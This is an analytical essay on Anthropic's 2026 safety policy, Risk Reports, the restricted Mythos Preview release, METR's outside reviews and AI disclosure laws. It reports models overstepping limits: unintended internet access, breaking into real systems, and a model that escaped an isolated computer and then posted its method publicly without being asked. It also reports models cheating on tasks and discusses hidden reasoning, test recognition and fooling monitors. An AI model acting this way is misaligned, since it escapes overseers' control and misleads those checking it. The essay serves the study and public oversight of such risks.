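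Anthropic also disclosed two unreleased models. Model 2 was somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5, the company's most powerful model on sale, and Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic had no plan to release it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* says that Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3% on a test of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers. He suggests that Anthropic may have held Model 2 back because it had specialised the model for internal work, thought it too dangerous to sell, or worried that it would help competitors move faster. Without Anthropic's reason, it is unclear whether a Risk Report prevented the release. But under the 2024 policy, the public might never have learned that Model 2 existed.

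### The argument that misalignment risk is low

In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic rebuilt its case on misalignment around a formula. The report divides the risk into known misalignment, unknown misalignment that appears across many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones. The risk from each kind is the probability that it exists, multiplied by the harm it would cause and by the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to stop. The report then makes eight claims meant to show that each product is small.

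The first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, such as planning without visible reasoning or disguising their actions. The other claims depend heavily on it. If it is false, a model could pass a test by disguising its behavior, and monitoring could also miss the harm, so more than one term in the formula would be wrong. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic accepts that many of the other claims would then fail.

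He thinks the first claim is probably true for now, but he disputes the claim that safeguards are somewhat likely to stop harm from widespread, unknown misalignment. He argues that if a model were misaligned in many situations and nobody had noticed, the safeguards would already have failed. He also doubts that monitoring works as well as Anthropic believes. In the company's cybersecurity tests, models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and Anthropic noticed only when it looked back after incidents at OpenAI.

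Those tests probably explain the higher rating. On 30 July, Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into real computer systems in three incidents during testing. Five days later, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that in both cases the models were run without cyber safeguards for the tests. In the Risk Report, Anthropic argued that its evidence probably still supported a "very low" rating, but raised it to "low" because of the uncertainty. Mowshowitz agreed with the higher rating, even assuming that Anthropic's main claims were right.

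Anthropic also asked Mythos 5 to check the draft and gave it access to internal messages, documents and code. After 24 minutes the model produced a review, which Anthropic published. The review called the section candid and largely faithful, but criticised one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports" and pointed to repeated failures of a system meant to keep certain data out of training. It also objected that Anthropic had completely redacted one of the most informative incidents about the model's alignment. According to the review, senior staff had disagreed about raising the risk rating. Anthropic called the criticisms fair but published without fully addressing them, citing lack of time.

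A model cannot independently judge whether models like itself are safe, and the review notes this conflict of interest at the start. It still discloses an internal disagreement and an omitted incident. In 2025, Anthropic did not publish the human reviewers' criticism of the Capability Report for Opus 4.

### Eleven months without filters

The most serious disclosure in August was that the classifiers Anthropic uses to block help with biological weapons had not covered chats between Claude and the thousands of contractors who rate its answers for training. Anthropic launched the classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 but did not run them on any of these chats until April 2026. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access during that time and produced about 133 million exchanges.

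A setting meant only for internal use had switched off the filters and the logging, so Anthropic's reviewers never saw the conversations. Outside vendors had hired and vetted the contractors. Anthropic admitted that many vendors could not have screened out even low-skilled attackers, and that before April an attacker could probably have got a job testing the models for weaknesses.

Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had written, and the model flagged 1,197 conversations as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, which left 62. Staff read all 62 and a random sample of 30 from the red-teaming group. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations had both legitimate and potentially harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the lapse increased the actual danger, partly because most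 of the conversations were short.

That conclusion is plausible, but it depends on how many harmful conversations Sonnet 5 failed to flag, and reading the flagged ones cannot reveal that number. Anthropic also wrote that similar problems it did not know about were now more likely. It corrected its February rating for known weapons because it had not considered the contractors' platforms as a source of risk.

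The lapse also weakens the Safeguards Report for Opus 4. The policy allowed weaker safeguards only for trusted users, but the filters had not been running for tens of thousands of people whom Anthropic itself had not vetted. All the red-teaming in that report measured how well the filters worked when they were on.

A second incident involved fewer people but a stronger model. In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors had used a flaw to obtain an access key and were using models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the models they used included Claude Mythos Preview without the filters for biological weapons. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning about it and reported that nobody had stolen model weights or reached customer data.

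### Whether Anthropic broke its promise

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the promise to pause was central to the first RSP, and that policies like the RSP later served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Critics can fairly object that Anthropic kept the promise while that was easy and withdrew it as its models approached the levels where keeping it might have been hard.

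Anthropic argues that one company's restraint may achieve nothing, or do harm, if others do not join in. It wants outside bodies, ideally regulators, to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether the case is good enough. If a promise would not have survived serious competition, withdrawing it in advance is also more honest, and regulators and the public can then stop relying on it. Anthropic had always been able to amend the policy, so the promise never bound it as firmly as some readers assumed.

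Anthropic overstates how rigid the old policy was. In version 3.0, it writes that it had previously committed to adequate safeguards "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". But a footnote in the 2024 policy already made an exception for cases where competitors lacked equivalent safeguards. The old promise was therefore weaker than many critics remember. The exception also undermines the main reason for dropping the promise, because Anthropic could have kept it and used the exception when needed.

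Mowshowitz objects more broadly to companies rewriting their thresholds. The original idea was that a company would commit in advance to specific actions if a model reached a given capability. He now expects any leading developer to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He accepts that companies must sometimes loosen their rules, since otherwise they would only ever adopt lax ones. But he wants much stronger justification for changing a rule when a decision is pending, and he wants companies to accept some loss to keep a promise even when they have come to think it is foolish. He also thinks Anthropic's and OpenAI's decisions about what to release look good so far.

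Mowshowitz had been sceptical of Risk Reports but changed his mind after reading the August one. He wrote that Anthropic had disclosed a lot that it didn't have to, some of it alarming. The contractor lapse supports his view. Anthropic ran models without the promised safeguards for eleven months, even though the old promise was in force for the first nine. No public evidence suggests that writing a Risk Report led Anthropic to the fault, but the new policy required it to report notable lapses, and it published this one in embarrassing detail.

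That is a good argument for publishing Risk Reports but not for giving up the promise to hold back, since Anthropic could have published the reports and kept the promise. The competitive pressure Anthropic describes explains why it might not want to delay a model, but not why it should tell its board and the LTBT only after the decision, or why doubt about a threshold should no longer count against release.

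## Claude Mythos Preview: a model held back from general release

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model so far, and gave only about 50 organisations access to it. It was the first model Anthropic assessed under the policy it had adopted six weeks earlier, and the first for which it published a system card without releasing the model generally.

### Who got the model and on what terms

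The organisations took part in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, alongside more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model only for cybersecurity, mainly to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source code. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage. After that, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

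Anthropic said it held the model back because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The company expected similar abilities to spread before long, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely, and it wanted defenders to repair important software first. Defenders needed the model to do this, which explains why Anthropic gave it to some organisations instead of keeping it internal.

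Anthropic didn't plan to sell Mythos Preview to the public, but it hoped to offer models of the same class to everyone once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It had not yet developed these safeguards for cybersecurity. For the Glasswing partners, it ran classifiers that monitored for misuse but blocked nothing, because a defender testing a system makes many of the same requests as an attacker.

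### What the tests found

Most of Anthropic's standard hacking tests were too easy for Mythos Preview. It solved all 35 puzzles in one set on each of ten tries, so Anthropic relied mainly on testing it with real software. Over several weeks, the model found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

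The model had improved even more at turning flaws into working attacks, which is harder than finding them. Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts on flaws in the Firefox browser. Mythos Preview succeeded reliably, though in a test setup without some of the browser's usual defences.

Outside testers reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network, a task they estimated would take an expert more than ten hours. They concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks from start to finish on its own. It failed on a simulated industrial network and found no new way out of an isolated test computer that was properly configured and up to date.

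### Whether the policy required the restriction

Anthropic wrote in a footnote to the system card that its decision to hold the model back from general release "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), the version then in force, has no threshold for cyberattacks.

Anthropic also found no reason to restrict the model when it assessed the four dangers the policy does cover. It already had classifiers for known biological weapons, and it thought the risk from new ones would stay low "even if we were to release the model for general availability". It conceded that Mythos Preview and many other models had already met the threshold for new weapons on a "very literal reading". Anthropic said it would probably revise the wording, and did so in May. But even on that reading, the policy would have called for stronger and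 broader safeguards, not for limiting the model to a few dozen customers.

Automated research was the risk most likely to trigger a duty to delay. The threshold was AI doubling the pace of progress. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, recent progress was 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the company split the data. Based on interviews with the people involved, Anthropic attributed the increase to advances by human researchers, but it admitted that this was the evidence it could least support in public. It concluded that the model was below the threshold, with less confidence than for any earlier model. If it had concluded otherwise, it would have had to delay only in certain competitive situations.

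Cybersecurity could still be the reason for holding the model back, because the policy sets minimum duties and leaves Anthropic free to be more careful. Anthropic made this explicit on 2 April, five days before the announcement, when it added that it might hold back a model even where no commitment applied. The policy also covers only the most extreme harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and a wave of cyberattacks could do enormous damage without reaching that level.

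Anthropic's position is coherent but uncomfortable. In April it warned that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe, and it considered the danger serious enough to withhold its best model from most customers. It then revised its safety policy three more times by July without adding a threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI already had such a threshold, so it restricted GPT-6 Astra on the basis of a formal finding.

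Anthropic does have cyber thresholds in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses to meet legal requirements. In June, Anthropic placed Mythos 5, a slightly stronger successor, in the lower of that framework's two tiers, which covers models that still need human input to complete large operations. The upper tier covers models that can run whole operations alone and develop new methods of attack. Outsiders could reasonably dispute this placement, given what testers had seen Mythos Preview do alone. Anthropic described the extra cyber safeguards on the June release as its own choice, so its only formal cyber thresholds don't explain its caution either.

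### The risk analysis published with the model

Anthropic's policy required a risk analysis for a more capable model, and the company published it in the system card and a separate 60-page update on misalignment. In the update, Anthropic rated the risk of the model causing serious harm on its own initiative as very low, but higher than for earlier models.

This analysis cannot have been the reason for the restriction. It doesn't cover deliberate misuse of the model, which was Anthropic's concern. It also takes the restriction as given, and for that reason leaves out the ways a misaligned model could do harm outside the company.

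Anthropic also disclosed an assessment it had made before its own staff could use the model widely. For 24 hours, it kept an early version out of tools that let a model act on company systems, while a team from alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen quick checks. The team combined its findings into one recommendation, which research leaders reviewed before lifting the block. Anthropic had not done this for any earlier model, and the policy did not require it.

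The team found no sign of hidden goals and recommended going ahead, and the model entered internal use on 24 February. Staff later observed a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. In one, a tester told the model to escape from an isolated computer and send a message to a researcher. It succeeded, and then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. Anthropic acknowledged that the 24-hour review had missed the most worrying behaviour, partly because the checks didn't include enough of the long, independent tasks in which that behaviour appeared. The company plans to repeat the review with future models.

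*Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required*, a critique posted online, argues that the published analysis came late because the launch partners had the model before 7 April. Anthropic confirmed in its announcement that many partners had been using it for several weeks. The policy requires the analysis when Anthropic "publicly" deploys a model, and a company could reasonably say that a private trial doesn't count. But Anthropic treated the April release as triggering the requirement, even though that release was also private. Anthropic needs to define "publicly", because a developer that gives its strongest models to selected customers first could otherwise delay its analysis until long after outsiders have them.

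### The wider release in June

On 2 June, Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations to the programme. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by then. This suggests the head start was useful, though a flaw remains dangerous until someone fixes it and users install the fix.

A week later, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public as Claude Fable 5, with extra safeguards. It sells the same model to vetted partners as Claude Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards removed. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that less than three months earlier, the company had regarded no existing safeguards as sufficient. Anthropic's Dianne Na Penn said in Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) that the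 timing was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails".

The main safeguard is a set of classifiers. When they detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 usually answers instead of Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions. The classifiers also cover attempts to copy the model's abilities and some work on building rival models. Anthropic keeps all traffic for 30 days to spot attacks spread over many requests.

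This design simplifies the safety argument because Anthropic only had to show that the classifiers would reliably keep the new model's hacking skills out of the public's reach, not that the public could safely have them. In Anthropic's cyber tests, the classifiers triggered consistently, and Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8. Those tests didn't include attempts to get around the classifiers, so the red-teaming matters more. Outside testers in a bounty programme spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic concluded that breaking the safeguards was extremely difficult but not impossible.

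In the June system card, Anthropic also filled the gap in its April analysis by considering how a misaligned model in general use might undermine research at other AI companies or decisions in major governments. It kept its overall rating at very low. Anthropic relied on "a few very lightweight assessments" to judge whether the model would behave differently in those settings, which is weak evidence on a question that general release had made more important.

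Anthropic later suspended access to both models. According to its product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, it restored Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations after the US government lifted export controls. The strongest restriction on these models therefore seems to have come from a government rather than any company report. By December, Anthropic was selling Fable 5.2 to the public and offering Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model, to vetted security teams and life scientists.

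### Two readings of the decision

Readers immediately disagreed about the footnote. In the LessWrong discussion of *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, one view was that the policy had failed to control the release. A commenter replied that Anthropic might simply have found a specific danger of a kind the policy did not cover.

On the more favourable reading, the case shows that testing and written analysis inform a company's decisions even where no rule applies. The evidence for testing is good. Anthropic wrote that it restricted the model because of what it found in the cyber tests. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* describes an accidentally leaked blog post, drafted before the launch, in which the company warned that such models could outpace defenders. The concern therefore predates the launch, but the draft doesn't show that Anthropic had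 ever planned a general release.

A shortage of computing power may also have led Anthropic to restrict the model. Mythos Preview cost two and a half times as much to use as its June successor, and Anthropic openly rationed Fable 5 on its subscription plans because it expected more demand than it could serve. But a shortage wouldn't explain why partners could use the model only for cybersecurity. The restriction also kept Anthropic from selling its best model widely for two months, which makes its safety explanation more believable.

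On the less favourable reading, Anthropic made its most important release decision of the year without relying on its formal reports. A comparison of its findings in April, when it restricted access, and in June, when it opened it up, supports this:

| Danger | Mythos Preview, April | Mythos 5 and Fable 5, June |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | very low but not negligible | low but not negligible |
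| New chemical and biological weapons | low, with substantial uncertainty | low, but higher than for any earlier model |
| Misaligned models | very low, but higher than for earlier models | the same |
| Automated AI research | below the threshold | below the threshold |
| Public access | none | yes, with extra safeguards |

None of the risk ratings fell between April and June, and the two for weapons got worse, yet the public gained access. The safeguards, however, had changed, especially those for cybersecurity, which the policy's thresholds don't cover.

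The less favourable reading is therefore right about the reports, but it leaves out an indirect effect of the policy. Anthropic modelled its cyber classifiers on those it had built against biological weapons to meet the ASL-3 standard. Without that work, Anthropic would probably have needed longer to make a public version safe enough to release.

The favourable reading is weakest on Anthropic's written analysis. Anthropic published plenty of evidence that the model was good at hacking, but in April it didn't say what level of ability would be too dangerous for general release or what standard the new safeguards had to meet. Outsiders therefore had no earlier standard to check against when it declared in June that the safeguards were "robust enough for a general release". For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic had at least explained how it interpreted its standard and how often it expected a jailbreak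 to be available. Anthropic held Mythos Preview back voluntarily, as its policy would have allowed a general release in April.

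## Checks from outside: METR's reviews and disclosure laws

Outsiders have been unable to check most of the companies' written arguments because the evidence behind them is internal. METR, the nonprofit that proposed safety frameworks in 2023, has seen more of Anthropic's evidence than any other outside group that publishes its findings. Between October 2025 and November 2026, it published five reviews of Anthropic's reports. In all five, METR agreed that the risk was low but found weaknesses in the argument.

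| Review | What METR could see | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | full report, internal review, test data, written answers, one employee interview | checked before publication, nothing changed |
| Sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | full report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | could veto; one point reworded |
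| February Risk Report, automated research, May 2026 | extra document with an internal review, survey questions and monitoring results | could veto; nothing removed |
| August Risk Report, misalignment, 20 October 2026 | internal version of the report only | could veto; nothing removed |
| August Risk Report, automated research, 5 November 2026 | private version of the report, interviews and extensive internal data | could redact anything non-public |

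### The pilot review of 2025

METR spent more than two months on the first review. It read the full report and sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of statements that had to be true for the argument to work. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would make its written reasoning look misleadingly innocent. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out, and a monitor that reads its reasoning would miss them.

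Anthropic first answered that it had put a negligible amount of such pressure on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. This is the best evidence in the reviews that an outside reader can improve a report, because METR's question led Anthropic to correct a factual claim, not just wording.

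METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists three significant issues, down from six in an earlier draft. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that misaligned reasoning might be simple, almost instinctive, and never appear in writing. The model might also recognise a test without writing that it had, which would make good behaviour in tests less reassuring. And Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage, such as poisoning the data used to train later models. METR still considered serious sabotage unlikely, partly because Opus 4 wasn't very capable.

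METR had limited means of checking what Anthropic told it. It could not verify the company's figures for effective compute. It asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers to the checklist, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. That person's account matched the answers. A single interview can help catch honest mistakes, but it would probably not expose deliberate deception.

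Anthropic had cut technical details about training, data filtering and the differences between its models. METR thought the cuts were justified but asked for a public summary of the evidence that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic added some of this information.

### Two reviews of Claude Opus 4.6

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, published in March 2026, contains two major disagreements with Anthropic. The first was about the tests for dangerous goals. Anthropic's case depended on the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to fool these tests. METR marked its view of this claim as "uncertain", though it at least mostly accepted the report's other three main claims. It wanted a proper study of how often the model recognised tests and whether it then behaved differently.

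METR also had its own evidence. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, it had caught Opus 4.6 cheating 19 times and Opus 4.5 five times, though it warned that it had not used the same methods to look for cheating in both models. Anthropic's tests had missed some of this behaviour, and METR suspected that they had missed other things, although cheating on a programming task is far less serious than plotting a catastrophe.

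METR's second disagreement was with how Anthropic had established what the model could not do. Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 employees, which METR didn't trust to catch a dangerous new ability. METR asked for falsifiable predictions, such as the length of task at which the model would fail.

Anthropic also told METR privately that its experiments on whether the model could secretly complete a suspicious side task had methodological problems, and that the published score was probably too high. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected faults.

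The report had five redactions. METR thought they were reasonable overall, although it would have released some information from one and relabelled another. METR also reworded one minor point in its own review to reveal less about how training had changed between models. Anthropic revised the report after seeing METR's draft review, and METR then dropped two significant issues and six minor ones.

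METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR (2026) said it was more confident in this because the model had already been on public sale for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence for a reviewer to use, but executives cannot have it before a launch, so METR's agreement in March supports the original release decision less than it appears to.

The May review was harsher. METR (2026) wrote that, based on the February Risk Report alone, it would likely have disagreed that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had become too easy, and the company again relied mainly on the survey of 16 people.

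The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was zero. The survey's text also described it as a way to rule the threshold in or out, and included a question about abilities that "we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording could push people towards reassuring answers.

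Five of the 16 gave a higher answer at first. Anthropic contacted those five, but not the people who had given reassuring answers, and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR saw only summaries of these conversations, though nothing in them suggested strong pressure. Even with the count corrected, 15 people put the chance below 50%, which does not come close to showing that the risk is very low.

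METR also found a gap in Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic argued that the model could not fully automate research, but AI can greatly speed up research that people still direct. METR accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because, after months of public use, there were no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of science.

The review took two months and applied only to Opus 4.6 and weaker models. By the time METR published it on 8 May, Anthropic's staff had been using the much stronger Claude Mythos Preview for ten weeks.

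Anthropic could have vetoed either of these reviews but did not. It also allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, so a suppressed review would at least have been noticeably absent. METR said it wanted future agreements to cover redactions only.

### The October 2026 review

Anthropic still had a veto over the next review, and METR had less material to work from. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relies solely on the internal version of the August report and describes the work as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic removed nothing from the review, and the reviewers changed no conclusions during Anthropic's checks.

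The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to the safeguards or the training meant to give the models good aims. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

This criticism is serious even though the rating stood. Limited capabilities are reassuring only until someone builds a more capable model, and Anthropic was improving its models quickly. METR had also relied on limited capabilities when it reviewed Opus 4 a year earlier. If better models no longer have those limits, the safety argument has to rest on tests and monitoring, the parts METR trusts least.

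The redactions in the August report also mattered more than those in the sabotage report. Jurkovic and colleagues read examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In March, by contrast, METR had said that redacted information had little influence on its conclusions.

### Assessors inside the companies

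On 15 October, five days before that review came out, Anthropic announced a much closer arrangement with METR. It said in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. They have company computers, a place to work, and nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. It cannot veto what they publish about risk, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

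The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's power. Unlike a bank, Anthropic can end the arrangement, and METR cannot order it to change its practices as an examiner's agency can. Still, a company without a veto loses its most direct way to bury a bad finding, and people with access to internal systems can look for evidence that nobody thought to put in a report.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements for four embedded assessors: METR; Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models; and Transluce and Goodfire, which develop ways to examine what happens inside a model. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

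Delaying publication can do as much damage as redaction. If an assessor finds a problem in October and publishes it in December, customers may already have been using the model for weeks. OpenAI's framework previously called for outside testing only when the company judged that a launch warranted it, so a standing arrangement is an improvement, but the arrangement is too new to show whether the assessors will influence any release.

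### November 2026: the threshold declared met

METR's work inside Anthropic had begun before the announcement. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR committed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment for this work, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

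They were studying the danger that METR had found the February report addressed least well. Anthropic's threshold for this danger is a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that both expected and observed progress count, and that automated research must plausibly be the cause.

In the first week of November, Anthropic told investors in its S-1 that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. An S-1 is the document an American company files before selling shares to the public. Companies can be held liable for misleading statements in an S-1, so this statement carries more weight than one in a blog post.

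On 5 November METR published its findings. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was far from certain, and wouldn't have been surprised if the rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

The estimate comes largely from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, scores on this index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

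METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the pace went from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have brought it to about 1.7. So the case that Anthropic had crossed the threshold was plausible but not overwhelming, and it depended on how strictly one read the rule about the cause of the acceleration.

METR also reviewed the August report's section on automated research and judged that the report had understated the acceleration. In public, Anthropic had described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less definite in private. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it added that it "seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private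 report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic's public sentence may have been literally true. But the threshold was exactly two, and readers of the public report would not have known that the company considered it plausible that it had already reached that figure. Only someone with both versions could point out this kind of omission. METR still agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low.

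Readers of METR's assessment then faced a similar problem. METR wrote in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to avoid speeding up other developers by releasing confidential information. That is a safety concern as well as a commercial one, since a list of the methods that doubled Anthropic's pace might help its competitors do the same.

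METR could publish its main conclusions freely, and it could say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. It included a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, and warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public therefore knows METR's judgement and roughly what it was based on, but cannot reproduce the reasoning. Anthropic had promised in October to make only narrow redactions, but in the first big test of that promise, the redactions covered most of the important evidence.

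The next day Cotra wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. Cotra works at METR but had not joined the project or seen the unredacted text. Mowshowitz (2026) stressed another of METR's findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that METR had seen no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

On 10 November, Anthropic amended its S-1 and declared the threshold met. It said it based the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from its current models. The policy allows this. The wording also meant that Anthropic did not have to say its models had crossed the threshold earlier, perhaps before the August report came out.

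At most, METR's publication made it harder for Anthropic to delay the declaration. The dates are consistent with METR having forced it, but Anthropic had already told investors that it might be about to meet the threshold, and it had the same data as METR.

### The review the policy now requires

A model that crosses this threshold is "highly capable" under the RSP. If a Risk Report covers such a model and is too heavily redacted for readers to judge its conclusions, Anthropic must get an outside review of the report.

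The November assessment suggests that the redactions would be heavy enough, at least on automated research. But Anthropic has to publish its next Risk Report by mid-February 2027. It could say that every model in it is still below the threshold, in which case the review would remain voluntary.

A company would look odd if it declared a threshold met and then avoided the review that goes with it, and METR is already involved. The main weakness is that the policy's deadlines would let the reviewers' opinion arrive more than five weeks after the executives approve the report.

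### What the laws require in writing

METR sees what Anthropic agrees to show it. Governments have begun to require some of the same information by law, and three of the main texts can be compared directly:

| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | fines possible since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Who must write | companies that signed the code and offer models with "systemic risk" | developers of the largest models, with most duties for those above $500 million in annual revenue | large developers, above $500 million in annual revenue |
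| What they write | a safety framework and a report on each model | a framework, a report on each new model, summaries of risk from internal use, incident reports | a framework and incident reports, among other disclosures |
| Which officials see it | the EU's AI Office | the state's Office of Emergency Services, for internal use and incidents | a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
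| What the public sees | summaries, where needed to assess or reduce the risk | the framework and the model reports, with redactions | the framework, with redactions |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The EU code is the most demanding. It is voluntary, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed it because following it is the simplest way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that doesn't sign still has to meet the act's requirements another way. The fines are for breaches of the act itself.

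Under the chapter on safety and security, a company has to write a Safety and Security Model Report before it puts a model on the European market. In it, the company explains why it considers the risks acceptable, what safety margin remains, and what would have to change for that judgement to no longer hold. It also describes how it decided to go ahead and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. It attaches samples of the model's output from tests and any available reports from outside evaluators.

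The AI Office must receive the report by the time the model goes on sale, without redactions unless national security law requires them. A company acting in good faith can send an interim version first and the full one within 15 working days. For its most capable models, a company must update the report at least every six months, and sooner if something undermines the report's reasoning. The report is close to a Capability Report and a Safeguards Report combined, except that it goes to a regulator that can fine the company.

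California's SB 53 requires more public disclosure. A large developer must publish a framework, follow it, and explain any significant change within 30 days. By the time it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its assessment of catastrophic risk and the role of any outside evaluators. A system card can serve as this report. The company may redact trade secrets and information whose publication would endanger security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

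The developer also sends the Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from its internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it proposes. These summaries are not public. The developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalties.

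New York copied much of this approach but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Large developers must also register with a new, permanent state office whose job is to monitor them.

Illinois has gone further on checking the documents. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it as the first state law with such a requirement.

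### Where the law goes beyond the companies' promises

The largest difference is who gets to read the full argument, and when. OpenAI and Google never promised to routinely show their internal reports to anyone outside the company. Google's framework offers information to governments only when a model poses an "unmitigated and material risk". Under the EU code, all three companies must give the AI Office a full account of every covered model they release in Europe, including those they consider safe. Officials can see how a company made a decision even when that isn't in the public system card.

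SB 53 also covers launches like Google's 2025 release of Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. The dispute then was about voluntary pledges and the meaning of "experimental". Now a large developer must publish its report by the time it makes a new frontier model available to outsiders, whatever it calls the launch.

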